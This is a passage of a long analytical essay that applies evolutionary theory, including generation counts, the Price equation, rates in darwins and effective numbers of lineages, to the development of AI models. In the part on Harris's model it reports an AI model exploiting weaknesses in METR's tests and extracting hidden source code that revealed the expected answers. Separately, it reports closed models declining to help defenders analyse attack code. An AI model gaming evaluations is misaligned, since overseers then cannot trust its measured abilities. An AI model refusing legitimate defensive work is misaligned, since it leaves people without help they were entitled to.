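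Finally, a few hundred generations in a flask include many births. Each of Ratcliff's populations contained about a billion cells at the end of a day, nearly all of them new since the last transfer. Over 60 days, that comes to almost 60 billion births per population. Published successes may also make the evolution of multicellularity in such experiments seem more common than it is, since Herron and colleagues think there have surely been many experiments in which it did not evolve.

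The experiments show that a long geological delay doesn't have to mean the first step required billions of years of gradual improvement. The right conditions may have been missing for most of that time, which would fit Mills and colleagues' doubts about improbable steps. But the experiments used billions of cells over 300 generations, so they give little reason to expect the same result from a few hundred successive versions of one AI model.

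### Three clocks for AI models

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, 1,269 days later. In that time, Lenski's bacteria would pass through about 8,400 generations, at 6.64 a day, and humans through about a sixth of one. The number of AI generations depends on whether a generation means a new base model, a public release, or a round of selection inside the company.

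Lists of record-setting models provide useful dates but do not show descent. GPT-4, o1, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, all from OpenAI, have set records on an index of capabilities that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests, but rival developers have also held records. In March 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus displaced GPT-4 at the top of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. Claude 3 Opus was a competitor of GPT-4 rather than its descendant, so counting it as the next generation would be a mistake.

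It is therefore better to follow one developer. The table below lists OpenAI's main releases, leaving out smaller versions and some intermediate updates.

| Release | Date |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 November 2023 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 |
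| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 |

The first and last rows are eleven steps apart, an average of about 115 days per step. Including every minor update would raise the number of steps, but in some of these eleven, the later model may not descend from the earlier one. OpenAI released o3 seven weeks after GPT-4.5, but o3 belonged to a separate series of models, beginning with o1, that reason at length before answering, so the two may have been more like cousins than parent and child.

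New base models are fewer and harder to count. OpenAI described GPT-4o as a single new model trained on text, images and sound together, and GPT-4.5 as a scaling up of initial training. This suggests at least two new base models after GPT-4. OpenAI does not routinely disclose which of its other releases share a base, and a new name is only weak evidence of whether the base is new. Two to six new base models over the whole period seems a reasonable guess.

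Developers that publish their weights tend to disclose more. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, and the next month released R1, a reasoning model trained from the same base. It used that base again for an improved V3 in March 2025, and trained it further to make V3.1 that August. The series has three steps after V3 if each release counts as one, but none if a step requires a new base model.

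A third way to count generations is by the rounds of selection inside the developer. Before a release, engineers try different data and training methods, compare the resulting models, and carry the better ones forward. This resembles breeding, and it happens more times than the public sees. Developers do not usually publish the number of rounds. At one round a week, OpenAI would have completed about 180 between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. To match the generation rate of Lenski's bacteria, it would have needed one about every three and a half hours.

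Counting each adjustment to a model's weights would give a far higher number. A developer that trains a base model on 15 trillion fragments of text and adjusts the weights after every 15 million makes a million adjustments in one run. This appears to reach Boudry's "millions of rounds" within months, but each adjustment changes one network without producing several offspring that differ in success. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, it is closer to metamorphosis than to reproduction. Training can still give a model strong tendencies, including harmful ones, but a count of generations would not help to predict them.

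The table below shows how long each clock would take to reach a million generations.

| What counts as a generation | Rate | Time for a million |
|---|---|---|
| A human generation | One every 20 years | 20 million years |
| A new base model | Four in 1,269 days (middle of the estimate) | About 870,000 years |
| A main OpenAI release | Eleven in 1,269 days | About 316,000 years |
| An internal round of selection | One a week (assumed) | About 19,000 years |
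| A bacterial division in Lenski's experiment | 6.64 a day | About 410 years |
| A self-made copy in Hendrycks's scenario | 1,000 an hour | About six weeks |

If Boudry's figure is roughly right, AI models are far from it by any measure that counts whole models. For Hendrycks's conclusion to hold, current progress would have to continue, and the way models reproduce would also have to change, with agents making and testing their own successors.

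### How much a generation count can settle

A slight advantage can spread only so far in a small number of generations. In a very large population, where drift hardly matters, a variant with selection coefficient *s* multiplies its odds (its share of the population divided by the remaining share) by 1 + *s* each generation, or by (1 + *s*)ⁿ over *n* generations. A variant that starts at one per cent with a ten per cent advantage reaches only about 2.8 per cent after eleven generations and needs about 48 generations to reach half the population. Over 8,400 generations, an advantage of a tenth of one per cent would take a variant from one per cent to about 98 per cent.

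Eleven releases have therefore probably given selection little chance to refine AI models through many slight advantages, as it refined the eye. Strong selection needs fewer generations. A variant that doubles its odds every generation goes from one per cent of the population to 95 per cent in eleven generations. When Bozdag and colleagues put evolved yeast in competition with its ancestor, it rose from about half the population to 99.9 per cent in three days. A developer that moves all its customers to a new model replaces the old one in a single step.

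The formula also covers only variants that already exist. In Lenski's experiment, the ability to grow on citrate appeared in only one of twelve populations, after about 31,000 generations. An observer could not have predicted from a generation count which population would acquire it, or when. The uncertainty is greater for AI models, because engineers can introduce a new ability deliberately and one generation may bring far more change than a bacterial mutation does. The eleven steps from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra plainly produced a different model, whereas a bacterial population would almost certainly look much the same after eleven generations.

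## How much changes in one generation

How much a population changes in one generation depends on which members leave offspring and how much the offspring differ from their parents. Bacterial offspring usually differ very little, but a developer may change a new model's size, data and training method at once.

### Selection and transmission

Breeders predict the effect of one generation of selection with the breeder's equation, *R* = *h*²*S*. The selection differential, *S*, is the difference between the chosen parents' average and the whole population's average. The heritability, *h*², is the proportion of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences whose effects add up, and also the share of *S* that the offspring keep. The response, *R*, is the resulting change in the population's average. If the maize in a field averages 200 centimetres tall, a farmer breeds from plants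 that average 220, and the heritability is 0.4, the next crop should average 208.

This calculation assumes that without selection the offspring would, on average, be like their parents. That is reasonable for maize in a stable climate, but not for products that engineers deliberately improve. The Price equation, on which Hendrycks bases his broad definition of descent, does not need the assumption:

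Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*/*w̄*, *z*) + E[(*w*/*w̄*)(*z′* − *z*)]

Here *z* is a parent's trait value, *z′* is the average trait value of its offspring, *w* is its number of offspring, and *w̄* is the average of *w* across parents. The first part is the selection term, which is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second is the transmission term, which is the average difference between offspring and their parents, weighted by each parent's number of offspring.

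Suppose four AI models score 40, 50, 60 and 70 on a test, for an average of 55. Developers build no successor to the worst model, one to each of the middle two, and two to the best. If every successor is an exact copy, the new scores are 50, 60, 70 and 70, and the average rises by 7.5 points. The table compares this case with one in which random changes lower each successor's score by one point on average, and with two in which engineers add 30 points to each successor's score.

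| | Selection term | Transmission term | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Random changes | 7.5 | −1 | 6.5 |
| Designed changes | 7.5 | 30 | 37.5 |
| Designed changes, one successor per model | 0 | 30 | 30 |

When selection and design act together, 80 per cent of the improvement comes through the transmission term. Selection alone, however strict, could not raise the average above 70, the best score already present. Selection also needs several models to choose among, so when a developer replaces its only model with a single successor, the selection term is zero and any improvement falls under transmission.

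The split between transmission and selection depends on what counts as the reproducing unit, just as the generation count does. The engineers might have gained their 30 points by training twenty candidates and releasing the best. An analyst who counts only releases would then attribute the whole gain to transmission, while one who counts every candidate would attribute much of it to selection. A large transmission term therefore does not prove that the engineers knew in advance which changes would help.

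### Darwins and haldanes

Biologists have two standard units for the speed of evolution. A darwin is a change by a factor of *e* (about 2.72) per million years. The rate in darwins is ln(*x*₂/*x*₁)/Δ*t*, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are a trait's average at the start and end, and Δ*t* is the time between in millions of years. A haldane is a change of one standard deviation per generation. The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely individuals differ from the average. Suppose the bills in a population of finches average 10 millimetres, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the average rises to 10.1 in one generation of two years. The rate is 0.2 haldanes, or about 5,000 darwins.

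The breeder's equation can express change in haldanes. If a breeder uses only the top five per cent of a population, the parents are typically about two standard deviations above average. With a heritability of 0.5, the offspring average then shifts by about one standard deviation, or one haldane, so even severe selection produces limited change in a single generation.

Human technology can be used to test whether directed variation is faster. People change their tools on purpose and can copy improvements from anyone, whereas an animal inherits its genes from its parents. In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, Perreault (2012) compared 573 rates of change in artefacts with 503 rates of change in the bodies of living and fossil animals. The artefact measurements included the length of stone points, the thickness of pots and the diameter of clay pipe stems. He excluded laboratory results and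 animal populations that people had disturbed. He measured the rates in darwins because archaeologists often do not report standard deviations and because it is unclear how long a cultural generation lasts.

The artefacts changed at 4,709 darwins on average and the animals at 3,187, but these averages combine rates measured over very different intervals. The palaeontologist Philip Gingerich found that measured rates of evolution fall as the interval lengthens. Over a long interval, a trait may grow and then shrink again, so its net change is smaller than its total change. Many traits also stop changing once they work well, so their average rate falls as more time passes. If a bone grows by two per cent in a year and then stays the same for 999 years, its rate over the whole period is a thousandth of its rate in the first year.

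Perreault found the same pattern in technology and corrected for it by comparing rates over equal intervals. Over about a month, artefacts and animals both changed by roughly one per cent. Over a year, the typical rates were 21,989 darwins for artefacts and 14,707 for animals. Over a thousand years they were about 349 and 61, so a typical artefact measurement changed by 42 per cent and a typical animal measurement by six per cent. Technology also changed faster per generation when he assumed 20 years per human generation and left out fossils.

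This is good evidence that culture can outpace biological evolution, though the advantage over a single year is modest. The data may understate the fastest cultural changes because, when a pottery style changes abruptly, archaeologists often cannot tell whether the potters changed their methods or other people replaced them. Perreault also doubts how far the result extends beyond such artefacts, for example to institutions or the performance of information technology.

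### A task horizon in darwins

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes a measure that can be converted to the same units. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the 50 per cent time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to each model's results to find the task length at which the model has a 50 per cent chance of success. Task length is the time skilled people take, which serves as a measure of how hard the task is for them. The model may finish much faster.

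METR (2026) estimated in January that GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 one of 214 minutes. OpenAI released the two models 2.4 years apart, so the rate is ln(214/3.5)/0.0000024, or about 1.7 million darwins. Perreault's fitted rates for the same interval are about 13,000 darwins for artefacts and 7,000 for animals. The fastest single rate in his artefact data is about 615,000 darwins, for the length of iron and steel projectile points in Saskatchewan. OpenAI's main series of releases went from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in six steps, so the horizon roughly doubled at each step on average.

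Gingerich's finding is a reason not to project this rate far ahead. METR estimates that the horizons of leading models doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. These are rates of about 1.3, 1.9 and 2.8 million darwins. The shorter periods again have higher rates, but all three periods end at the same time, so the likely reason here is that progress sped up. The rate also depends on the set of tasks. On METR's earlier set, the horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 to 138 minutes for GPT-5, which gives only 1.35 million darwins.

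More basically, the comparison with body size is weak because a task horizon, unlike the length of a bone, depends on the choice of tasks and on the decision to score models by human working time. Suppose we instead measured each model's chance of completing a task that takes a person five minutes. With the type of curve METR uses and an assumed slope of 1, GPT-4 would succeed 41 per cent of the time and GPT-5 98 per cent. The rate of change between them would then be about 360,000 darwins.

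Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR (2026) reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by sight than for software tasks. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the tasks AI can handle are much shorter in real research than on benchmarks, and that the gap is growing. Perreault averaged over many ordinary artefacts, while METR tracks the best models on work at which they have improved quickly. A fair comparison would include tasks at which AI models have barely improved.

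Some errors in the time horizons have less effect on the rate of change. If METR had overestimated every task length by half, the ratio between two models' horizons and the rate in darwins would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than ten per cent in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

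An error that affects strong and weak models differently does not cancel out when their horizons are compared. In March 2026 METR (2026) corrected a mistake that had made its fitted curves too shallow, which tended to overstate the horizons of strong models and understate those of weak ones. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. If GPT-5's horizon fell by the full 20 per cent and GPT-4's did not change, the rate would be 1.6 million darwins instead of 1.7 million.

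A larger problem is that the test can no longer reliably measure the best models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks behind these figures. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a further round of tests, which METR published in November 2026. That round added tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

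### Harris's model of AIs that design their successors

People have done much of the work of designing AI models so far. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) asks what would happen if AI programs designed their own successors while people decided how much computing power each received. Harris starts with a standard biological model and replaces its random, reversible mutations with a directed tree of programs. Each program branches into the successors it might design, and a line of descent never returns to an earlier program.

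In each generation, the model multiplies the amount of each program by its fitness, which is the computing power that people allot to its descendants. It then divides the result among the program's possible successors, according to the probability that the program designs each one. People do not control these probabilities. In symbols, **y**(*t* + 1) = **QFy**(*t*), where **y** lists the amounts of all the programs, **F** contains their fitnesses and **Q** contains the design probabilities.

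A program's own fitness does not determine its long-run success, because its successors may be much better or worse at winning computing power. Harris therefore defines a lineage exponent, the average factor by which a program's whole line of descendants multiplies per generation in the long run. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. If each line starts with one unit, A's is three times as large as B's after one generation, so a developer that judged programs only by their immediate performance would choose A. But B's line is larger by the third generation, and after ten generations it has 512 units while A's has 3. The lineage exponents are 1 for A and 2 for B.

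Fitness in this model does not always rise over time. Under the Price equation, average fitness cannot fall without mutation, because fitter members leave more offspring and the offspring inherit their fitness. This result is Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. With mutation, average fitness can fall if the transmission term is large and negative. In Harris's simplest example, each program has only one possible successor, which is worse than the program before it. People can withhold computing power from these programs, but they have no better program to give it to, so fitness can fall to zero.

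Harris restores progress by assuming that a fixed share of every program's offspring are locked copies, which have the same fitness as the original and make only further copies of themselves. Suppose a program with a fitness of 2 makes one tenth of its offspring locked copies, while its other offspring and all their descendants have a fitness of 0.5. The locked copies double each generation while the rest halve, so after two more generations they rise from 10 to 64 per cent of the population. A failed redesign therefore cannot destroy what earlier programs achieved. Harris proves that if fitness has an upper limit, nearly all the population eventually comes close to the highest fitness that any line of programs can reach or approach.

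Requiring only that a fixed share of offspring be at least as fit as their parents helps less. This sets a minimum for the population's long-run growth, but average fitness can still rise and fall. If fitness has no upper limit, even locked copies do not prevent large numbers of poor programs from appearing repeatedly.

Developers do something similar when they keep an old model's weights and return to it if a successor disappoints. But Harris gives each program a fixed fitness, whereas a model that served customers well two years ago may no longer do so because their needs have changed. His equations also treat the population as a continuous quantity, so chance can never wipe out a small reserve of locked copies, which is a serious simplification when there are only a few programs.

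Harris notes that his model also leaves out communication between AIs, alliances and strategic competition between lineages, and any way for AIs and people to respond to each other's behaviour. A program in the model cannot change how it designs successors after seeing what other programs do. It also cannot have two parents, so the model excludes merging code or reusing parts of another system. Communication could matter a great deal, because if one lineage can learn a method from another, its success is no longer independent of the other's.

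Harris also considers programs that gain computing power both by being useful and by deceiving the people who judge them. If a program can be fully useful and fully deceptive at once, then with locked copies and limited fitness both traits rise to their maximum. He suggests judging programs by automated tests, which would remove the advantage of deceiving human judges. The tests would still leave an incentive to cheat on them. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited weaknesses in the tests so often that its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

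Current practice does not yet match this model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI use, though with great uncertainty. However, staff told METR that most research advanced with AI assistance rather than fully autonomously. People therefore still influence which successors are designed and which receive computing power.

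### When large steps can replace small ones

A designed step can replace many rounds of selection when the designers know what to change and can check the result. For example, Ratcliff and colleagues had to select for snowflake yeast, but Bozdag and colleagues could make it by deleting one gene. Bozdag's group apparently had no such shortcut to clusters large enough to see, and relied on selection for those.

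AI models show a similar contrast. They have improved quickly at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and training can reward correct ones. They are weaker at tasks that require judging what is worth doing. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. An AI system that can't yet design good tests will struggle to direct its own improvement in areas that lack them.

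Large steps are also riskier when the designers cannot predict their effects. A change to the training data may make a model better at programming but less honest, and the developer may notice only the improvement. Small steps make it easier to find which change did the damage. Human technology changes in both large and small steps. *Game-Changing Innovations* notes that the record of prehistoric stone tools contains sudden large shifts separated by long periods of smaller ones.

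In a transition in individuality, developers could probably design the outward form of a collective quickly. They could release a team of agents that share a memory, divide their work and can only be copied together. It is harder to design in advance a team that will hold together, because that depends on what its members do when one can gain at the others' expense. Hammerschmidt and colleagues designed the life cycle of their bacterial mats, but cheating cells could still destroy a mat from within. Developers could test teams of agents for such behaviour in simulations, which may be much faster than growing bacteria. But they would still need many trials, and the simulations would have to include the kinds of conflict that arise in use.

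## How many independent lineages there are

Hugging Face held 2.96 million public model repositories in August 2026, up from 2.43 million in January, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Most are little used, and 85.6 per cent have had fewer than 200 downloads. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) narrows the field to about 1,500 mainline open language models, on which much of the rest is built.

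A still smaller group advances the field. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Stanford HAI's annual survey, counts 95 notable models released in 2025. It uses a list that Epoch AI compiles by hand, choosing models for advances in performance, historical importance or frequent citation. Companies working without academic partners made 87 of the 95, including 19 from OpenAI, 12 from Google and 11 from Alibaba. Not all of these were frontier models. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which presents Epoch AI's estimates of how much computing power the top frontier developers use, covers five companies.

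Lawmakers often define advanced models by training compute, the amount of arithmetic used in training. The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed this threshold by the end of 2028. These counts are partly guesswork because many developers keep their training compute secret. Epoch AI therefore also looks for models whose test scores match or exceed those of weaker models known to be above the threshold. Even an exact count would overstate the number of lineages, because one developer can train many large models and a fixed threshold becomes cheaper to cross as chips improve.

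### The effective number of lineages

A simple count gives a lineage that nearly everyone uses the same weight as one that hardly anyone uses. Ecologists and economists avoid this by calculating an effective number:

*N* = 1 / Σ*p*ᵢ²

Here *p*ᵢ is the share that belongs to lineage *i*, and the sum is the chance that two random picks come from the same lineage. If four lineages have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the sum is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, and the effective number is 3.3. If one of the four has 97 per cent and the others have one per cent each, the effective number is about 1.06. This figure describes only how even the shares are at one moment, so it differs from effective population size (Ne), which concerns drift.

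The result depends heavily on what the shares measure. Stanford HAI lists twenty organisations that made notable models in 2025, and their shares of those models give an effective number of about ten. Derivatives are much more concentrated. Lambert and Brand trace new derivatives on Hugging Face through a tag that names the parent model. They exclude models with five or fewer downloads and copies merely converted to another file format. In February 2026, 69 per cent of new derivatives came from Alibaba's Qwen family, 11 per cent from Meta's models and about 10 per cent from Google's. The effective number is therefore about 2.0, regardless of how other developers divide the remaining tenth.

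Cumulative totals look less lopsided. Constellation Research, an analyst firm, quotes a Hugging Face report that lists 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models and 82,506 of Google models. The Qwen total is 2.6 times Meta's. Among these three developers alone, the effective number is 2.6. But the Qwen total appears to include format conversions, which create no new variant for selection to act on. The AI Wire reports 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to a single format. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives. This figure is presumably higher because Alibaba also counts other platforms.

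Actual use of open models is more evenly spread. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models from many developers, gave Lambert and Brand data on the ten most used open models each month. In January 2026, DeepSeek's models handled 31.1 per cent of the text and Xiaomi's 27.2 per cent. The effective number lies between about 3.6 and 5.9, depending on how other developers shared the rest. Shares can change quickly, and Meta's fell from 37.4 per cent to zero in the year to January 2026.

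The figures for derivatives and OpenRouter exclude closed models, whose developers don't release the weights. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites a Mozilla report that open models account for 20 per cent of AI use by volume of text and 4 per cent of revenue. Qwen's dominance is therefore weak evidence of how many lineages the models most people use belong to, though it is good evidence of what people build on when they can choose a base model freely.

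### Why separate developers may not be independent

Nearly all large language models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Developers also train them on heavily overlapping collections of web pages. Two companies that have never shared code may therefore produce models that behave in many of the same ways.

Some developers train their models on the output of other companies' models. DeepSeek, for example, trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers and released them alongside R1. These models have weights from one company and learned behaviour from another. Developers can also train on other companies' output by accident, because recent web pages contain some of it. Staff who change employers also carry methods with them.

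A developer can also build directly on a rival's weights. According to The AI Wire, most American open models released in 2026 with more than 100 billion weights build on Chinese models. These models are branches of Chinese lineages, so counting one lineage per company would overstate the number of independent lineages.

Outsiders often cannot see how much training data and code two developers share. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that models with disclosed training data received 79.3 per cent of downloads in 2022 but 39 per cent in 2025. Stanford HAI found that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025. Researchers therefore have to judge independence largely from how models behave.

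### Correcting for correlation

If *n* lineages have equal shares and the average correlation between them is *r*, their effective number is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The formula comes from the statistics of averages. The average of *n* independent measurements, each with variance σ², has a variance of σ²/*n*. If every pair of measurements correlates at *r*, the variance of the average rises to σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. A smaller number of independent measurements would give the same variance, and the formula calculates that number. Eight lineages with an average correlation of 0.5 count as 8/4.5, or about 1.8.

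| Average correlation | 5 lineages | 8 lineages | 20 lineages | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8 | 20 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.65 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The effective number of lineages cannot exceed 1/*r*, so when the correlation *r* is high, new developers add almost nothing to it. Unequal shares reduce the number further. If *S* is the sum of squared shares, the effective number is 1/(*S* + *r*(1 − *S*)). The four lineages with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent would count as 1.5 at a correlation of 0.5, compared with 3.3 at zero correlation.

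The correlation between models used to count lineages must be measured on the trait of interest. Two models may make the same mistakes in chemistry but refuse different requests, so models from eight developers could count as two lineages for one trait and six for another.

### Shared mistakes

Agreement on correct answers is poor evidence that two models are connected, because good models should answer correctly however their developers trained them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked at wrong answers. They used results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. On the larger leaderboard, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 12.7 per cent expected if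 they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the smaller leaderboard, the figures were 60 and 33.3 per cent.

Random choice is a weak baseline for shared errors, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and even unrelated models may pick the same one. Answer keys also contain errors, so two models that give the true answer to a wrongly marked question appear to share a mistake. This could partly explain why Kim and colleagues found more correlated errors among more accurate models, since wrongly marked questions make up a larger share of those models' apparent mistakes.

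Coming from the same company or using the same base architecture each raised agreement on the larger leaderboard by only seven or eight percentage points, so most of the agreement also occurred between models from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models, but plausible wrong answers could hardly explain such a close match.

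Kim's group also had 20 models from five developers rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 résumé-job pairs and subtracted their ratings from the models'. These differences correlated at about 0.65 between models of average accuracy from different companies. Unlike the rates of agreement, this correlation can go directly into the formula, and five developers then count as 1.4 independent ones.

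However, this correlation probably exaggerates how alike the models are, because every difference includes the human rater's error. If the models and the human made independent errors of the same typical size, the differences would still correlate at 0.5. With errors of equal size, a measured correlation of 0.65 implies a correlation of only 0.3 between the models' own errors. The five developers would then count as 2.3 independent lineages. Both estimates concern judgements of résumés and may not hold for a trait such as honesty.

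Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure called CAPA to separate similarity from accuracy:

κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

The observed agreement, *c*_obs, is how often two models give the same answer, calculated from the probability each assigns to every option. The expected agreement, *c*_exp, is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree if they spread their mistakes evenly across the wrong options. Suppose two models each get 90 per cent of four-option questions right. If they were independent, both would be right 81 per cent of the time and make the same mistake 0.3 per cent of the time, so *c*_exp is 81.3 per cent. If they agree on 88 per cent of the questions, κ is about 0.36. Independent models would score 0, and a higher score means more similar mistakes.

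They applied the measure to 130 models' answers on two tests of knowledge and reasoning. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group that came from other developers. Similarity increased strongly with accuracy, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. This is surprising because developers make many of their own choices during that training, which might be expected to make their models less alike. Errors in the answer keys could inflate the trend here too, but it appeared on both tests and in individual subject categories.

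Developers often use one AI model to judge another's answers, which could make lineages still more alike. Goel and colleagues found that such judges favour models similar to themselves. A large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model 67 per cent, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test. A judge used to select training data might therefore favour answers like those of its own model family.

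### The same metaphor for time

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that different models also write similar responses to requests with no single right answer. The researchers examined more than 70 models, including 25 in detail. They gave each model 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description, and collected 50 responses to each. They converted every response to a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how closely these lists matched. The average similarity between different models' responses to the same request was between 0.71 and 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for responses to unrelated requests.

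The models also used some of the same wording. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both described a range of phone cases with the phrase "with bold, eye-catching". When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river, and the responses seemed to form two groups, the smaller one about weaving. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or text written by other models might be responsible, but did not test either explanation.

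In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, published in September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues weaken this result considerably. They argue that responses to the same request will look similar even when their ideas differ, because they share a subject and a format. When they compared such responses, the typical similarity was about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8, which Jiang's group had treated as a sign of strong similarity. In the original study, pairs of responses to the same request passed that mark two to three times as often. Some similarity therefore remains unexplained, but much of the headline figure comes from answering the same question. Without a comparable set of human answers, it is impossible to tell whether the models are unusually uniform.

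Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new metaphors for time from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Rivers appeared in 80.5 per cent of them and weavers in only 13.6 per cent, less often than sculptors or pickpockets. The models also offered many rarer comparisons, such as glaciers and candles. Among the 617 responses that used a single metaphor, the effective number of comparisons was 1.86, using a related formula that gives rare categories more weight. But time was one of the least varied of the twelve subjects they tried, so this figure would be a poor estimate for creative writing in general.

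### Where models differ

The same studies also contain evidence that models differ. On Kim's larger leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose different answers 58 per cent of the time. In Schaeffer's experiment, 132 responses offered several metaphors instead of one, and most of these came from five of the 15 models. The models clearly differ in how they interpret a request, even though most of them choose river metaphors.

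An experiment by Goel and colleagues shows that models can also differ in what they have learned. Using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, they trained larger models on answers from smaller ones specialised in a task, and trained comparison copies of the larger models on the correct answers. The larger models trained on the small models' answers were right on 42 per cent of the test questions that the small models got right and the comparison models got wrong, so they had apparently learned something that training on correct answers had not brought out. The larger models also gained more on tasks where the two models had initially differed more. Even the larger models were small, however, and in the leaderboard data mistakes became more alike as models improved.

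Models may differ most in what they refuse to do, since companies set many of these limits deliberately. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company's staff asked closed frontier models to analyse the attackers' code. The AI Wire reports that these models declined because of their safety restrictions, so the staff used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Because the closed models all refused, this single incident suggests that counting developers would overstate independence here too, although one open lineage that behaved differently was enough to get the work done.

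## Effective population size and drift among a few lineages

When there are fewer lineages, chance can have a larger effect on which of them leave successors. If a developer closes after a quarrel among its founders, its models' traits may disappear with it, however good the models were. Population geneticists calculate how large such effects can be by starting from a mathematical model in which chance alone determines the outcome.

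### The Wright–Fisher model

The Wright–Fisher model, which R. A. Fisher and Sewall Wright developed in the 1920s and early 1930s, treats reproduction like filling a new bag of marbles by drawing from an old one. In its haploid form, each individual has one parent and carries one copy of each gene. Each of the *N* members of a new generation copies the variant of a parent picked at random from the *N* members of the old generation. The old generation then dies.

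A convenient measure of diversity, *H*, is the chance that two members of the population carry different variants. Two members of the new generation have the same parent with probability 1/*N*, and then they must match. Otherwise they differ as often as two members of the old generation did. Expected diversity therefore falls by a factor of 1 − 1/*N* each generation:

*H*ₜ = *H*₀(1 − 1/*N*)ᵗ

If eight lineages each start with a different variant, *H*₀ is 1. After five generations *H* is (7/8)⁵ ≈ 0.51, so about half the diversity is gone. A population of a thousand would take nearly 700 generations to lose as much. In each generation, each of the eight has about a one in three chance of leaving no offspring. After 13 or 14 generations, on average, the whole population descends from one of the original eight.

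### Unequal success and bottlenecks

Wright introduced effective population size (Ne) in 1931 because few real populations follow these rules. *The Importance of Effective Population Size in Conservation and Biodiversity Monitoring* quotes his remark that parents may leave very different numbers of offspring "either through selection or merely accidental causes". Either cause reduces Ne below the number of parents.

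For a haploid population of constant size, Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, give the formula

Ne = (*N* − 1)/σ²

Here σ² is the variance in the number of offspring, the average squared distance from the mean of one. The table applies the formula to eight lineages.

| Successors left by each lineage | σ² | Ne |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | No limit |
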